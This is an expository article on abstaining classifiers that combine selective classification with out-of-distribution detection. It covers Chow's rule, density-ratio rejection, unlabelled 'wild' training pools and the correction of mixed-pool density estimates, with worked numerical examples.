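# Out-of-distribution data in the training pool for selective classification and abstention

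## Abstaining classifiers and the unlabelled training pool

An abstaining classifier is a machine-learning model that may decline to label an input. A person, often an expert, can then review the declined cases. Abstention makes sense wherever a wrong label does more harm than no label, as in medical imaging. Such a model should decline inputs that it would probably get wrong and inputs unlike anything in its training data. Researchers long treated these two kinds of input as separate problems.

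A classifier that sorts animal photographs by species might learn from labelled pictures of cats, dogs and horses. Users then upload a blurred picture of a cat that could pass for a small dog, and a picture of a lorry. The cat picture is *in-distribution* (ID) because it comes from the same distribution as the labelled training data, which also includes blurred pictures. One of the classifier's labels is correct for it, though the classifier may choose another. The lorry picture is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) because it comes from a different distribution, and none of the classifier's labels is correct for it.

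### Two reasons to abstain

Selective classification deals with in-distribution (ID) inputs that are hard to classify, such as a blurred photo of a cat. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as choosing a classifier together with an abstention rule, which accepts or rejects each input. The pair should make as few errors as possible on accepted inputs while rejecting no more than a fixed share of ID inputs.

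The classic solution is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections. It rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and abstentions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and c for an abstention. If the top class has probability p, the average penalty for labelling the input is 1 − p, so abstaining is better when 1 − p is greater than c. With c = 0.2, the classifier rejects any input whose top class has a probability below 0.8, so it passes a blurred image of a cat with probabilities of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog" to a person. The quantity 1 − p is the *conditional risk* r(x), the probability that the classifier's label for an ID input x is wrong.

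OOD detection deals with inputs like the lorry. The abstention rule should accept as few OOD inputs as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of ID inputs, and this objective doesn't use the species labels. The best rule rejects x when the *density ratio* g(x), the OOD density at x divided by the ID density at x, is high. Roughly, g(x) is how much more common pictures like x are among OOD inputs than among the animal pictures.

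Thresholding the network's top probability, as Chow's rule does, is a "remarkably effective baseline" for OOD detection according to Narasimhan and colleagues, but it has a basic flaw. The class probabilities add up to one over the known species, so they give the chance of "cat" assuming that the picture shows one of those species, not the chance that it does. A network's boundary between cats and dogs also extends into regions where it has seen no pictures, so a lorry that falls far on the cat side can be classified as a cat with 99% confidence. Better-calibrated probabilities would not fix this. Narasimhan and colleagues show that rejecting can be the right decision even when the true top probability is close to one, because the input may be far more common among OOD data than among ID data.

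A pure OOD detector has the opposite weakness. If blurred cats are common in the training data, their density ratio is low, so the detector accepts them.

*Selective classification with OOD detection* (SCOD) is the combined task: reject OOD inputs and also the ID inputs that the classifier would probably get wrong. In the version of Narasimhan and colleagues, the classifier and the abstention rule together minimise

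(1 − c_fn) · P_in(wrong label and accepted) + c_fn · P_out(accepted),

where P_in and P_out are probabilities over ID and OOD inputs, and c_fn, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the user puts on accepting an OOD input. A cap on the fraction of all test inputs that the rule may reject keeps it from simply rejecting everything.

That cap is a limit on *coverage*, the fraction of all test inputs, ID and OOD together, that the rule accepts. If ρ is the fraction of test inputs that are OOD, then

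coverage = (1 − ρ) · (ID acceptance rate) + ρ · (OOD acceptance rate).

In an invented example, a rule accepts 90% of animal pictures and 20% of other uploads. If the OOD share of uploads rises from a tenth to half, coverage falls from 83% to 55%, even though the rule has not changed.

In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) measured how well each signal performs alone. Their ID data were ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, and one of their OOD sets contained 49,000 pictures from 980 other categories. They scored each rule by the area under a curve that plots a weighted sum of the two kinds of mistake against the ID acceptance rate, so lower is better. Top-class probability alone scored 17.47%, an estimated density ratio alone 14.14%, and a weighted sum of conditional risk and density ratio 6.10%. They learned the density ratio from clean OOD examples, which few real users have, but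 the combined rule's large advantage suggests that the two signals carry different information.

### The wild pool

A classifier can estimate conditional risk from labelled animal pictures. The density ratio is harder to estimate because one of its two densities describes inputs that the owners have never collected. One remedy is Outlier Exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019. The developer collects an auxiliary set of outliers and trains the network to be less confident on them. For the animal classifier, these might be a large folder of pictures of vehicles, buildings and food, with every animal picture removed.

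In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to outlier sets gathered offline. First, the outliers may not resemble those the deployed system receives. For example, the developer of an animal classifier might collect photos of food, while users upload photos of lorries. Second, the set takes work to clean, because any animal photos left in it would train the network to treat animals as outliers.

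Their alternative is to train on what the deployed classifier receives anyway. A *wild pool* is an unlabelled training sample that mixes ID and OOD inputs without saying which is which. Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe it with a contamination model that goes back to the statistician Peter Huber:

P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out.

Each input in the pool comes from the OOD distribution with probability π and from the ID distribution otherwise. If the owners of the animal classifier save 10,000 uploads and π is 0.1, about 1,000 uploads will show something other than a known animal, but the owners won't know which ones.

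Such logs are attractive mostly for practical reasons. A running system produces them with almost no extra effort, they need no annotation, and they often resemble future inputs more closely than a set assembled offline. The drawback is that they mix ID and OOD inputs. In Outlier Exposure, every auxiliary example is supposed to be an outlier, but with π = 0.1, nine in ten pool inputs are ordinary animals, so a method that treats the whole pool as outliers trains mostly against its own ID data.

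In the experiments, however, the pools are usually artificial. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues both built theirs by mixing benchmark datasets in proportions they chose. They could therefore set π themselves, whereas the owner of a real log does not know its value.

The idea predates its use in deep learning. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, and Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in the longer *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, studied a learner that has a sample of normal data and an unlabelled sample that may contain novelties. The standard method declared an input novel wherever the normal density was low. They pointed out that this method assumes novelties spread evenly over the region that normal data occupy, and that it can perform arbitrarily badly when they do not. They proposed training a classifier to tell the normal sample from the unlabelled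 one. A single novelty among common normal inputs looks normal, but many of them make the unlabelled sample denser there than normal data alone would, and a classifier can detect the excess. Katz-Samuels and colleagues brought this approach to deep networks in 2022 with WOODS, which trains the OOD detector and the ordinary classifier together. In the same year, Xia and Bouganis (2022) named and formalised SCOD. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues then joined the two lines of work by using a wild pool to solve SCOD. The approach has since spread beyond images, and Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, applies it to unlabelled text from language models to detect hallucinations.

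### Why labelled ID data are not enough

Cheapness alone would make the pool a convenience. The stronger argument for it is a theorem about what a learner can achieve without one.

The theorem concerns *PAC learnability* ("probably approximately correct"). Suppose a user wants a rule within some tolerance of the best possible one, and accepts some small chance of failure. The problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm can meet these demands for every data distribution, using a sample size fixed in advance. Tighter demands may require more data, but the sample size cannot depend on the distribution, because the learner does not know it.

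Franc and colleagues prove that SCOD is not PAC learnable from ID data alone. They show by reduction that an algorithm able to learn SCOD could also learn a version of OOD detection in which each kind of mistake has a fixed penalty. Fang, Li and colleagues had already proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can learn that version of OOD detection from ID data alone.

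A toy example, separate from the published proof, shows that the best abstention rule can depend on which OOD inputs arrive. Suppose the rule can use only whether a picture shows an indoor or an outdoor scene. Half of the animal pictures are indoor scenes and half are outdoor, the classifier labels all of them correctly, and its owners insist on accepting at least half of the animal pictures. Every OOD upload shows furniture indoors on one website and a lorry outdoors on another. The best rule accepts only outdoor pictures on the furniture site and only indoor pictures on the lorry site, so neither site accepts any OOD uploads.

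The labelled animal pictures look the same on both sites, so a learner trained only on them has no basis for choosing between the two rules. Let a and b be the probabilities that its rule accepts indoor and outdoor pictures. The owners' demand means that a + b is at least 1, so either a or b is at least one half. On one of the two sites, then, the rule accepts at least half of the OOD inputs, however many labelled pictures it was trained on, while the best rule for that site accepts none.

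With π = 0.2, indoor scenes make up 60% of the unlabelled pool on the furniture site and 40% on the lorry site, but 50% of the labelled pictures on both. A modest number of logged uploads is therefore enough to tell the two sites apart.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and there are three ways to avoid it. In one trivial case, the learner has only one abstention rule to choose from, so the problem reduces to ordinary classification.

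Another approach is to assume something about the data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) find that if only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the input space is bounded, OOD detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single rule can come close to the best result on the ID data and on every possible OOD distribution at once. The two websites break this condition, since no rule does well on both. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the necessary sample size vary with the distribution. OOD detection is then learnable if a gap of known width separates ID from OOD inputs, because the learner can accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. Assuming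 only that ID and OOD inputs never coincide is not enough, even under this relaxed definition.

How far such assumptions hold depends on the application. A clean gap between animals and lorries is plausible, but it is much less plausible for one of the OOD sets that Franc and colleagues use, in which a marbled newt counts as OOD and a common newt as ID. Garov and Chaudhuri set the class labels aside in their main analysis, so their positive results apply to cases like the lorry but not to cases like the blurred cat.

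The remaining option is to use more data, which the wild pool provides. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a learner with a normal sample and an unlabelled one can approach the best detector in a suitably limited class as both samples grow, whatever the distribution of novelties. The guarantee requires π to be above zero, weakens as π shrinks, and covers only the kinds of novelty that the pool contains. Theoretical support is less complete for the full SCOD problem. Franc and colleagues offer a method that uses a pool, with its own assumptions and good experimental results, but they give no positive theorem to match their negative one. The practical gains can still be large. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class set of small photographs, Katz-Samuels and colleagues report that the share of OOD inputs accepted was on average 48.10 percentage points lower with WOODS than with a strong method trained on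 ID data alone, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

### Three quantities and their symbols

Results with wild pools depend on three things that are easily confused. The *pool OOD share*, π, is the fraction of the wild pool that is OOD. The *test OOD share*, ρ, is the fraction of test or deployment inputs that are OOD. *Source match* holds when the pool's OOD inputs come from the same distribution as the test OOD inputs, whatever the values of π and ρ. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the matched case "stationary" and the mismatched case "non-stationary".

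Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. If people upload more lorry photos to the animal site, ρ rises, but π does not change for the pool saved last year. If people stop uploading lorries and start uploading furniture, both shares may stay the same even though the sources no longer match.

Published experiments do not always vary the share of OOD data in the training pool separately from its source. Narasimhan and colleagues report one CIFAR-100 comparison with a pool that is 90% OOD, from a different source than the test outliers, and another with a pool that is 10% OOD, from the same source as the test outliers. Comparing the two does not show whether a difference comes from the share or from the source.

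The notation adds a trap of its own, because papers use π in opposite senses.

| Source | Pool OOD share (π here) | Test OOD share (ρ here) |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | π | π (pool and test inputs share one distribution) |
| Katz-Samuels and colleagues | π | no symbol |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | 1 − π_mix | 1 − π*_in |
| Franc and colleagues | π_O with the superscript "tr" | π_O |

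Narasimhan and colleagues use π_mix for the ID fraction, so their pool with π_mix = 0.1 has a pool OOD share of 0.9. A reader who applied the convention of Katz-Samuels and colleagues would mistake that share for 0.1. Franc and colleagues use ρ for coverage.

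## The best abstention rule and where the test mixture enters it

If a developer knew the conditional risk r(x) and the density ratio g(x) of every input exactly, they could derive the best abstention rule in a few lines of algebra. In each version of the problem below, the rule rejects an input when a weighted sum of r(x) and g(x) exceeds a threshold. The weights differ between versions, and only some versions have weights that depend on ρ, the OOD share of the test inputs.

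### A price for every outcome

The shortest derivation assigns a loss to each possible outcome. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, call this the cost-based model. In the simplest version, the loss for labeling an ID input is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is correct. The loss is ε₁ for rejecting an ID input, ε₂ for accepting an OOD input, and ε₃ for rejecting an OOD input, where ε₃ < ε₂.

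The decision on one input does not change the cost of any other, so each x can have its own calculation. In the test stream, ID inputs at x have density (1 − ρ)·p_in(x) and OOD inputs have density ρ·p_out(x). Accepting x therefore costs, on average,

(1 − ρ)·p_in(x)·r(x) + ρ·p_out(x)·ε₂,

and rejecting it costs

(1 − ρ)·p_in(x)·ε₁ + ρ·p_out(x)·ε₃.

The best rule rejects x when the first amount is larger. Move the ε₃ term to the left, divide everything by (1 − ρ)·p_in(x), and write g(x) for p_out(x)/p_in(x). The condition becomes

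r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · ρ/(1 − ρ) · g(x) > ε₁.

If no ID input occurs at x, g(x) is infinite and the rule rejects x. For the inputs it accepts, the best label is the most probable one, because the choice of label affects only r(x).

Suppose the owners of the animal classifier assign a loss of 0.2 to each rejected picture, whatever it shows, to account for a person's time, and treat labelling an OOD picture as being as bad as mislabelling an animal. Then ε₁ and ε₃ are both 0.2 and ε₂ is 1. If a tenth of uploads are OOD, the rule rejects a picture when r + 0.089g exceeds 0.2. It rejects a blurred cat with r = 0.45 because r alone is above the threshold. A lorry that the network labels a cat with high confidence might have r = 0.01 and g = 50, and the rule rejects it because of the g term. If pictures like a soft toy dog are equally common among OOD uploads and animal pictures, g is 1, and with r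 = 0.05 the toy's score is 0.14, so the rule accepts it. If half of all uploads are OOD instead, the chance that such a picture is OOD rises from one in ten to one in two. The weight on g rises to 0.8, and the rule rejects the same picture with a score of 0.85.

Chow's rule is the case ρ = 0, where the second term disappears and only r(x) > ε₁ remains. Narasimhan and colleagues use a slightly different set of penalties that yields both of the classic rules. They put c_in on rejecting an ID input, c_out on accepting an OOD input and the remaining weight on ID errors, so that the best rule rejects when

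(1 − c_in − c_out)·r(x) + c_out·g(x) > c_in.

If the user gives no weight to accepting out-of-distribution inputs (c_out = 0), this is Chow's rule with the threshold c_in/(1 − c_in). If the user gives no weight to misclassifying in-distribution inputs (c_in + c_out = 1), the first term vanishes and the rule becomes pure density-ratio rejection, which rejects whenever g(x) exceeds c_in/(1 − c_in).

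The combined rule can also be read as Chow's rule with a threshold that depends on the input. The more OOD-like the input is, the lower the conditional risk at which the rule abstains. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example with nine known classes and one unknown class that no fixed threshold can handle. Its two cases have identical probabilities over the known classes but very different probabilities of the unknown one, so Chow's rule makes the same decision in both, even though the best decision can differ.

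### Limits in place of prices

Few users can assign values to ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃. Franc and colleagues (2023) note that the cost of a wrong label and the cost of a rejection are often measured in different physical units. A limit on how much the rule may reject is easier to specify, and the two SCOD papers from 2024 use different limits.

Narasimhan and colleagues cap the fraction of all test inputs that the rule rejects. In their objective, given earlier, accepted OOD inputs carry the weight c_fn, shortened here to c, and ID errors carry 1 − c. Rejecting inputs at x uses up the budget in proportion to how common they are in the test stream, (1 − ρ)·p_in(x) + ρ·p_out(x). Let λ be the price of one unit of budget. Then accepting x costs (1 − c)·p_in(x)·r(x) + c·p_out(x), rejecting it costs λ times the budget it uses, and dividing by p_in(x) as before gives the rule: reject when

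(1 − c)·r(x) + (c − λρ)·g(x) > λ(1 − ρ).

The user does not choose λ directly. A search over values of λ finds the one at which the rule rejects just as much as the cap allows, and the authors prove that such a value exists when the densities are continuous. (With discrete inputs, a large group can tie exactly at the threshold, and the rule may have to reject a random part of it.)

The formula is hard to read, because ρ appears in it twice and λ also changes with ρ. A rearrangement that does not come from the paper makes the effect plainer. Leave the budget terms together and divide by them, and the rule rejects when

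[(1 − c)·r(x) + c·g(x)] / [(1 − ρ) + ρ·g(x)] > λ.

The numerator is the loss the user avoids by rejecting x, and the denominator is the rejection budget this uses. The best policy is to reject the inputs with the highest ratio first, until the budget runs out.

Two invented inputs with c = 0.5 show how the order of rejection depends on ρ. Input A is a hard but ordinary picture, with r = 0.9 and g = 0.1. Input B is easy to classify but looks OOD, with r = 0.1 and g = 2. The numerator is 0.50 for A and 1.05 for B. As ρ approaches 0, both denominators approach 1, so B is rejected first. At ρ = 0.5, the denominators are 0.55 and 1.5 and the ratios are 0.91 and 0.70, so A is rejected first. The order flips near ρ = 0.38. A rule that can reject only one of these kinds of picture should therefore reject B on a site with few OOD uploads and A on a site with many, even though the classifier, the two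 pictures and c are the same on both.

Franc and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, fix the ID acceptance rate instead. Their rule must accept at least a fraction tpr_min of ID inputs, and it minimises (1 − α) times the error rate on accepted ID inputs plus α times the fraction of OOD inputs accepted. The same reasoning applies with a different budget. Rejecting x now uses up only p_in(x), because OOD rejections are free, so the bottom line of the ratio is 1 and ρ drops out. The error rate on accepted ID inputs is P_in(wrong label and accepted) divided by the ID acceptance rate, which the best rule can hold at tpr_min. After rescaling, the score is

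r(x) + [α·tpr_min/(1 − α)]·g(x).

With α = 0.5 and a target of 90%, the weight on g is 0.9. Input A scores 0.99 and input B scores 1.90, so the rule rejects B first whatever the value of ρ. The weight does depend on the target. When the rule accepts fewer ID inputs, its errors are averaged over a smaller group, so each error counts for more and g gets less weight. The rule would reject A before B if the target fell below about 42%.

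### Rates and counts

The flip between A and B may look backwards because more OOD traffic makes the budgeted rule less likely to reject the OOD-like input, whereas in the cost-based model more OOD traffic made the rule more likely to reject the soft toy.

The reason is that c multiplies the OOD acceptance rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 uploads are OOD. Accepting one of them raises that rate by one percentage point. If 500 are OOD, accepting one raises it by only 0.2 points, but rejecting one still uses a thousandth of the budget. So with c fixed, each OOD input matters less as OOD inputs become more common. In the cost-based model, each accepted OOD input adds a penalty of ε₂ however many there are, so the total penalty grows with ρ.

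The table compares the three objectives on the same two inputs. For the cost-based model it takes ε₂ − ε₃ = 1.

| Objective | Rejected first, ρ near 0 | Rejected first, ρ = 0.5 | Order changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on all rejections, c = 0.5 | B (1.05 against 0.50) | A (0.91 against 0.70) | ρ ≈ 0.38 |
| ID acceptance of 90%, α = 0.5 | B (1.90 against 0.99) | B (1.90 against 0.99) | never |
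| Fixed prices | A (0.90 against 0.10) | B (2.10 against 1.00) | ρ ≈ 0.30 |

Under the cap on all rejections, each ID error has an effective weight of (1 − c)/(1 − ρ) and each accepted OOD input has an effective weight of c/ρ. These weights are equal when c = ρ, and the ratio is then the probability that accepting x would be a mistake of either kind. For example, the middle entry in the first row means that, at ρ = 0.5, accepting A would be a mistake 91% of the time and accepting B 70% of the time.

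If ρ is larger than c, an ID error counts for more than an accepted OOD input, and a tight budget can make the rule favour accepting inputs that look more like OOD data. With c = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, for example, the weight on g is c − λρ = 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the rule uses its few rejections on blurred cats and accepts the lorries. The general theorem of Narasimhan and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that c_out lies between 0 and 1. A user who regards every mislabelled lorry as equally harmful would raise c as ρ rises, which avoids the problem.

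In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues also study two models that minimise the error rate on accepted ID inputs while accepting at least a set fraction of ID inputs. The bounded TPR-FPR model caps the fraction of OOD inputs accepted. The bounded precision-recall model instead requires a minimum *precision*, the fraction of accepted inputs that are ID. In both models, the best rule again has the form r + μg, where the limits determine μ.

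The TPR-FPR version does not contain ρ, since both of its limits are rates within one kind of data. Precision mixes the two kinds, so ρ comes back. For a precision of at least κ and an ID acceptance rate of φ, the OOD acceptance rate can be at most

φ · (1 − ρ)(1 − κ) / (ρκ).

With κ = 0.9 and φ = 0.7, the rule may accept up to 70% of OOD inputs at ρ = 0.1, which is a loose cap, but less than 8% at ρ = 0.5. The tighter cap raises the weight on g, so the weight changes with ρ in the same direction as in the cost-based model. At high enough ρ, there may be no rule that meets both limits.

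A synthetic test in the same paper shows roughly how much the weight matters. The ID data form three overlapping classes along a line, and the OOD inputs sit in a narrow cluster at the centre of the third class, where the classifier is confident. The rule had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. Conditional risk alone could not meet those limits. The density ratio alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on accepted ID inputs, a sum of the two with its weight fixed at 0.2 reached 14.3%, and a sum with a freely chosen weight reached 13.3%. Replacing the OOD cap with a precision floor of 90%, with ρ = 0.25, lowered the error rate of the freely weighted sum to 12.9%. By the formula above, that floor allows an OOD acceptance rate of 23%, slightly looser than 20%, which explains the small improvement.

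The gains were smaller on real photographs. The ID data were CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the OOD data were CIFAR-100. The error rate on accepted ID inputs was 0.676% for top-class probability, 0.665% for a score based on distance to the nearest training examples, and 0.652% for the sum of the two scores. This test used stand-ins for r and g, whereas the synthetic test used their exact values.

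### Which limit to choose

A cap on all rejections matches the constraint many operators face. If a site receives 10,000 uploads a day and its reviewers can look at 1,700, the site can reject at most 1,700, whatever the uploads show. The rule in the earlier coverage example, which accepts 90% of animal pictures and 20% of other uploads, rejects exactly 1,700 when ρ is 0.1. If ρ rises to 0.5, the rule still meets its ID acceptance target but rejects 4,500 uploads, 2,800 more than the reviewers can handle. Narasimhan and colleagues also consider the overall rejection rate more intuitive for practitioners to limit.

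The drawback is that the operator has to know ρ. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest estimating it by inspecting logged inputs, or assuming that it equals the OOD share of the wild pool. In their experiments, they treat ρ as known. They report that their method is robust to the value supplied, but A and B show that a large enough error can put inputs in the wrong order.

This dependence is Franc and colleagues' main argument against a total cap, because ρ is unknown in practice and often drifts. An ID acceptance target stays valid when ρ drifts, and a developer can set the threshold with ID data alone by choosing the value that accepts 90% of the samples. The ID target also gives an explicit formula for the weight on g, whereas the total cap requires a search for λ.

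They add that learning the best rule under a total cap requires clean OOD samples. That seems too strong. A larger λ always means fewer rejections, so once the developer has estimates of r, g and ρ, they can find the right λ by counting rejections on an unlabelled sample of current traffic. Both approaches need an estimate of g, which could come from a source such as a wild pool.

Drift is still awkward under a total cap, because the operator has to re-estimate ρ and recompute the weight on g as well as adjust the rejection threshold. If reviewers are overloaded and the operator only raises the threshold until the queue is short enough, rejections fit the budget again but the weight on g keeps its old value. If ρ has gone from 0.1 to 0.5, the rule will then keep rejecting B ahead of A when it should now reject A first.

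An ID acceptance target has the weakness that its best rule is the same whether OOD inputs make up half of the traffic or one upload in a million. This is convenient if the user cares about the fraction of OOD inputs that get through, but if the user cares about the number, α should rise and fall with ρ, and the rule again depends on the unknown OOD share. The ID target is probably the better default when nobody is measuring ρ and the review team can absorb swings in volume. When review capacity is the binding limit, it is hard to avoid using a total cap and tracking ρ.

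### Multiplying the scores instead of adding them

Before these derivations appeared, *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) proposed SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), a heuristic rule for SCOD that multiplies two scores. Xia and Bouganis had noticed that many OOD detectors do well partly by giving misclassified ID inputs scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. That helps separate ID from OOD data, but it hurts in SCOD, where the rule should reject the misclassified inputs too. SIRC aims to add information about OOD inputs without losing the ability to spot likely errors.

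SIRC starts from a confidence score S₁, such as the top-class probability, and a second score S₂ computed from the network's internal features, which should be lower for OOD inputs. If S₁ is the top-class probability, 1 − S₁ is an estimate of r(x), and the rule rejects when

(1 − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

exceeds a threshold. By default, a is three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on ID data, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. The second factor is then about 1.05 for an input with an average S₂, 2 for an input three standard deviations below average, and 21 for an input six below. For ordinary inputs, SIRC is almost the same as Chow's rule, and S₂ takes over only when it is unusually low.

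The best rule adds r and g, so either one can cause a rejection by itself. SIRC multiplies its two factors, so a very small first factor keeps the result small. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the network calls a lorry a cat with 99.9% confidence. The first factor is then 0.001, so the second has to exceed 300 for the lorry to be rejected, which requires an S₂ almost nine standard deviations below the ID average. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues both conclude for this reason that SIRC is not optimal in general, even if its two scores carry perfect information about r and g.

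How much this hurts performance in practice is less clear. In the ImageNet test described earlier, Franc and colleagues found a score of 6.10% for the weighted sum (lower is better) and 13.24% for SIRC with its default settings. But when they tuned both on the test data to find the best score each could reach, the weighted sum scored 5.88% and SIRC 6.59%. Across all five OOD sets, the tuned sum scored better on four, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points, and tuned SIRC scored better on one, by 0.06 points. So SIRC's default settings accounted for more of its deficit than its product form did.

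The sum also has a practical weakness, because it needs r and g to be on the right scales. If an estimate of g is ten times too large, its effective weight is also ten times too large, and many OOD detectors produce scores that are not density ratios. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the loss from plugging estimates into the best rule is at most a constant times the average errors in those estimates, but this bound is useful only when the errors are small. SIRC limits the harm from a bad second score by using the mean and spread of S₂ on ID data to set its scale, and by ignoring S₂ almost entirely for inputs that look ordinary.

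Adding a second score to the first helps more than SIRC does when the second score is good, and hurts more when it is bad. Xia and Bouganis, for example, trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes and set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified ID inputs. One of their second scores, the residual, measures how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of the ID data. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual performed worse than guessing. SIRC accepted 18.1% of these frames with the residual, against 17.6% for its first score alone. ViM, an existing detector that adds the residual to another score, accepted 44.6%, against 14.2% for that other score alone. On images of random noise, where the residual is informative, ViM accepted only 0.3% and SIRC 4.9%.

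Results from the other two papers fit this pattern. Narasimhan and colleagues compared their additive rule with SIRC, using the same feature scores in both, with ImageNet as ID data and eight OOD sets. They compared the area under the curve of risk on accepted inputs against the fraction rejected. The additive rule did better on five of the eight sets when both rules used the residual, but SIRC did better on all eight when both used the other score, the magnitude of the feature vector.

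Franc and colleagues found that improving the estimate of g reversed the ranking of SIRC and the sum. They estimated g from a pool that was half OOD, using both a standard model that does not account for the ID inputs in the pool and a corrected one. On the iNaturalist set of plant photographs, SIRC beat the sum by 4.34% to 5.15% with the standard estimate, but the sum beat SIRC by 4.16% to 8.02% with the corrected estimate.

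## Recovering the density ratio from a mixed pool

The combined rule needs the density ratio g, but the owners of the animal classifier have no clean sample of OOD inputs. They can instead train a second classifier to distinguish labelled pictures from pool pictures. Because the pool also contains animals, this classifier's output gives a diluted version of g, and recovering g from it requires π, the OOD share of the pool.

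### What the second classifier learns

Suppose the two samples are the same size and the classifier has unlimited data. Training with the usual logistic loss brings its output to the true probability that a picture x came from the pool. Dividing that probability by the probability that x came from the labelled set gives the ratio of the two densities:

u(x) = p_wild(x)/p_in(x) = [(1 − π)·p_in(x) + π·p_out(x)]/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π·g(x).

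If the pool is three times as large as the labelled set, these odds are three times too high, and dividing them by three recovers u.

With π = 0.1, a clear picture of a cat with g = 0 has u = 0.9. Even a perfect classifier gives it a 47% chance of having come from the pool, because nine in ten pool pictures are animals. A lorry with g = 50 has u = 5.9 and an 86% chance. A soft toy with g = 1 has u = 1 and a 50% chance for any π.

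For any π above zero, u rises whenever g rises, so both put inputs in the same order. A pure OOD detector uses nothing but that order. If its threshold on u accepts 95% of ID pictures, it accepts and rejects the same inputs as a detector that knows g exactly. WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, relies on this and never has to estimate π. (With finite data, a small π does make the order harder to learn.)

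### A sum needs the right scale

A SCOD rule adds the OOD score to the conditional risk r, so the size of the score matters as well as its order. If a developer uses u where the rule calls for g, with weight w, the score becomes

r(x) + w·u(x) = r(x) + wπ·g(x) + w(1 − π).

The last term is the same for every input, so a threshold set by counting accepted ID pictures absorbs it. The factor π remains, so the rule behaves as if the user had asked for an OOD weight of πw instead of w.

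Another invented example has two pictures and a weight of 1. Picture A is blurred but fairly ordinary, with r = 0.4 and g = 0.2. Picture B is easy to label but as common among OOD uploads as among animal pictures, with r = 0.05 and g = 1. The true scores are 0.60 for A and 1.05 for B, so the best rule rejects B first. With u in place of g and π = 0.1, A scores 0.4 + 0.92 = 1.32 and B scores 0.05 + 1.00 = 1.05, so the rule rejects A first. It makes this mistake whenever π is below 0.4375.

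More data would not help, because the example already assumes a perfect u. An ordinary OOD benchmark would not reveal the fault either, because the detector ranks OOD inputs correctly when used alone. As π shrinks, the rule approaches Chow's rule and the learned OOD score has less influence.

Developers can tune the weight on u using examples that include labelled OOD inputs. The best weight is w/π, and they would find it by search without knowing π. But developers who rely on a wild pool usually have no such examples and take w from a formula like that of Franc and colleagues, which assumes that g is on its true scale.

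### Undoing the mixture

Solving the formula for g gives the correction:

g(x) = [u(x) − (1 − π)]/π.

With π = 0.1, it turns A's 0.92 back into 0.2 and leaves B at 1. Narasimhan and colleagues prove the same identity, written in terms of the ID share.

In practice the developer has an estimate π̂. A short calculation, not taken from the papers, shows what an error in it does. Putting π̂ into the correction and the true formula for u into the result gives

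ĝ(x) = (π/π̂)·g(x) + (1 − π/π̂).

A wrong π̂ therefore multiplies g by π/π̂ and adds a constant. If π̂ is twice the true share, the OOD term is half the size it should be. Using u with no correction is the same as setting π̂ = 1, which treats the whole pool as OOD. The order of A and B is wrong only when π/π̂ falls below 0.4375, so with a true share of 0.1, π̂ can be as high as about 0.23 and the order will still be correct.

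Underestimating π has the opposite effect. With π = 0.1 and π̂ = 0.05, the OOD term doubles and the rule uses too many of its rejections on OOD-looking pictures. A clear cat with g = 0 also gets an estimated ratio of −1. Density ratios can't be negative, so many negative estimates may mean π̂ is too small.

The effect of the added constant depends on the limit the user has chosen. With an ID acceptance target, the developer sets the threshold separately from the weight, and the constant drops out. With a cap on all rejections, a single number λ fixes both the threshold and the weight on g. A constant in ĝ changes which λ meets the cap, and therefore the weight. An error in π̂ thus has a larger effect under this cap, unless the developer tunes the threshold and the weight separately.

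The correction restores the OOD term to its proper scale, but it also enlarges errors in u by the same factor. If the classifier's estimate of u is off by e, the corrected ratio is off by e/π. At π = 0.1, an error of 0.05 in u becomes an error of 0.5 in g, more than half the distance between A and B.

### What two samples can reveal about π

Statisticians call the task of estimating such a share *mixture proportion estimation*. Most of the work on it comes from positive-unlabelled learning, where a learner has examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class with everything else. Here the ID data serve as the known class.

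A labelled sample and a pool do not determine π, even when both are infinitely large. Suppose that 90% of uploads to the animal site are ordinary animal pictures and 10% are lorries. This pool could arise if π is 0.1 and the OOD source produces only lorries, or if π is 0.2 and the OOD source is a bot whose uploads are half lorries and half ordinary animal pictures. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the general construction, which can move any part of the known class's share into the unknown component.

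The data do limit how large the ID share of the pool can be, so there is a smallest possible π, but they can't rule out larger values. *DEDPUL* (2019), a method that compares estimated densities of classifier outputs, estimates this upper limit on the known class's share, though the true share may be lower.

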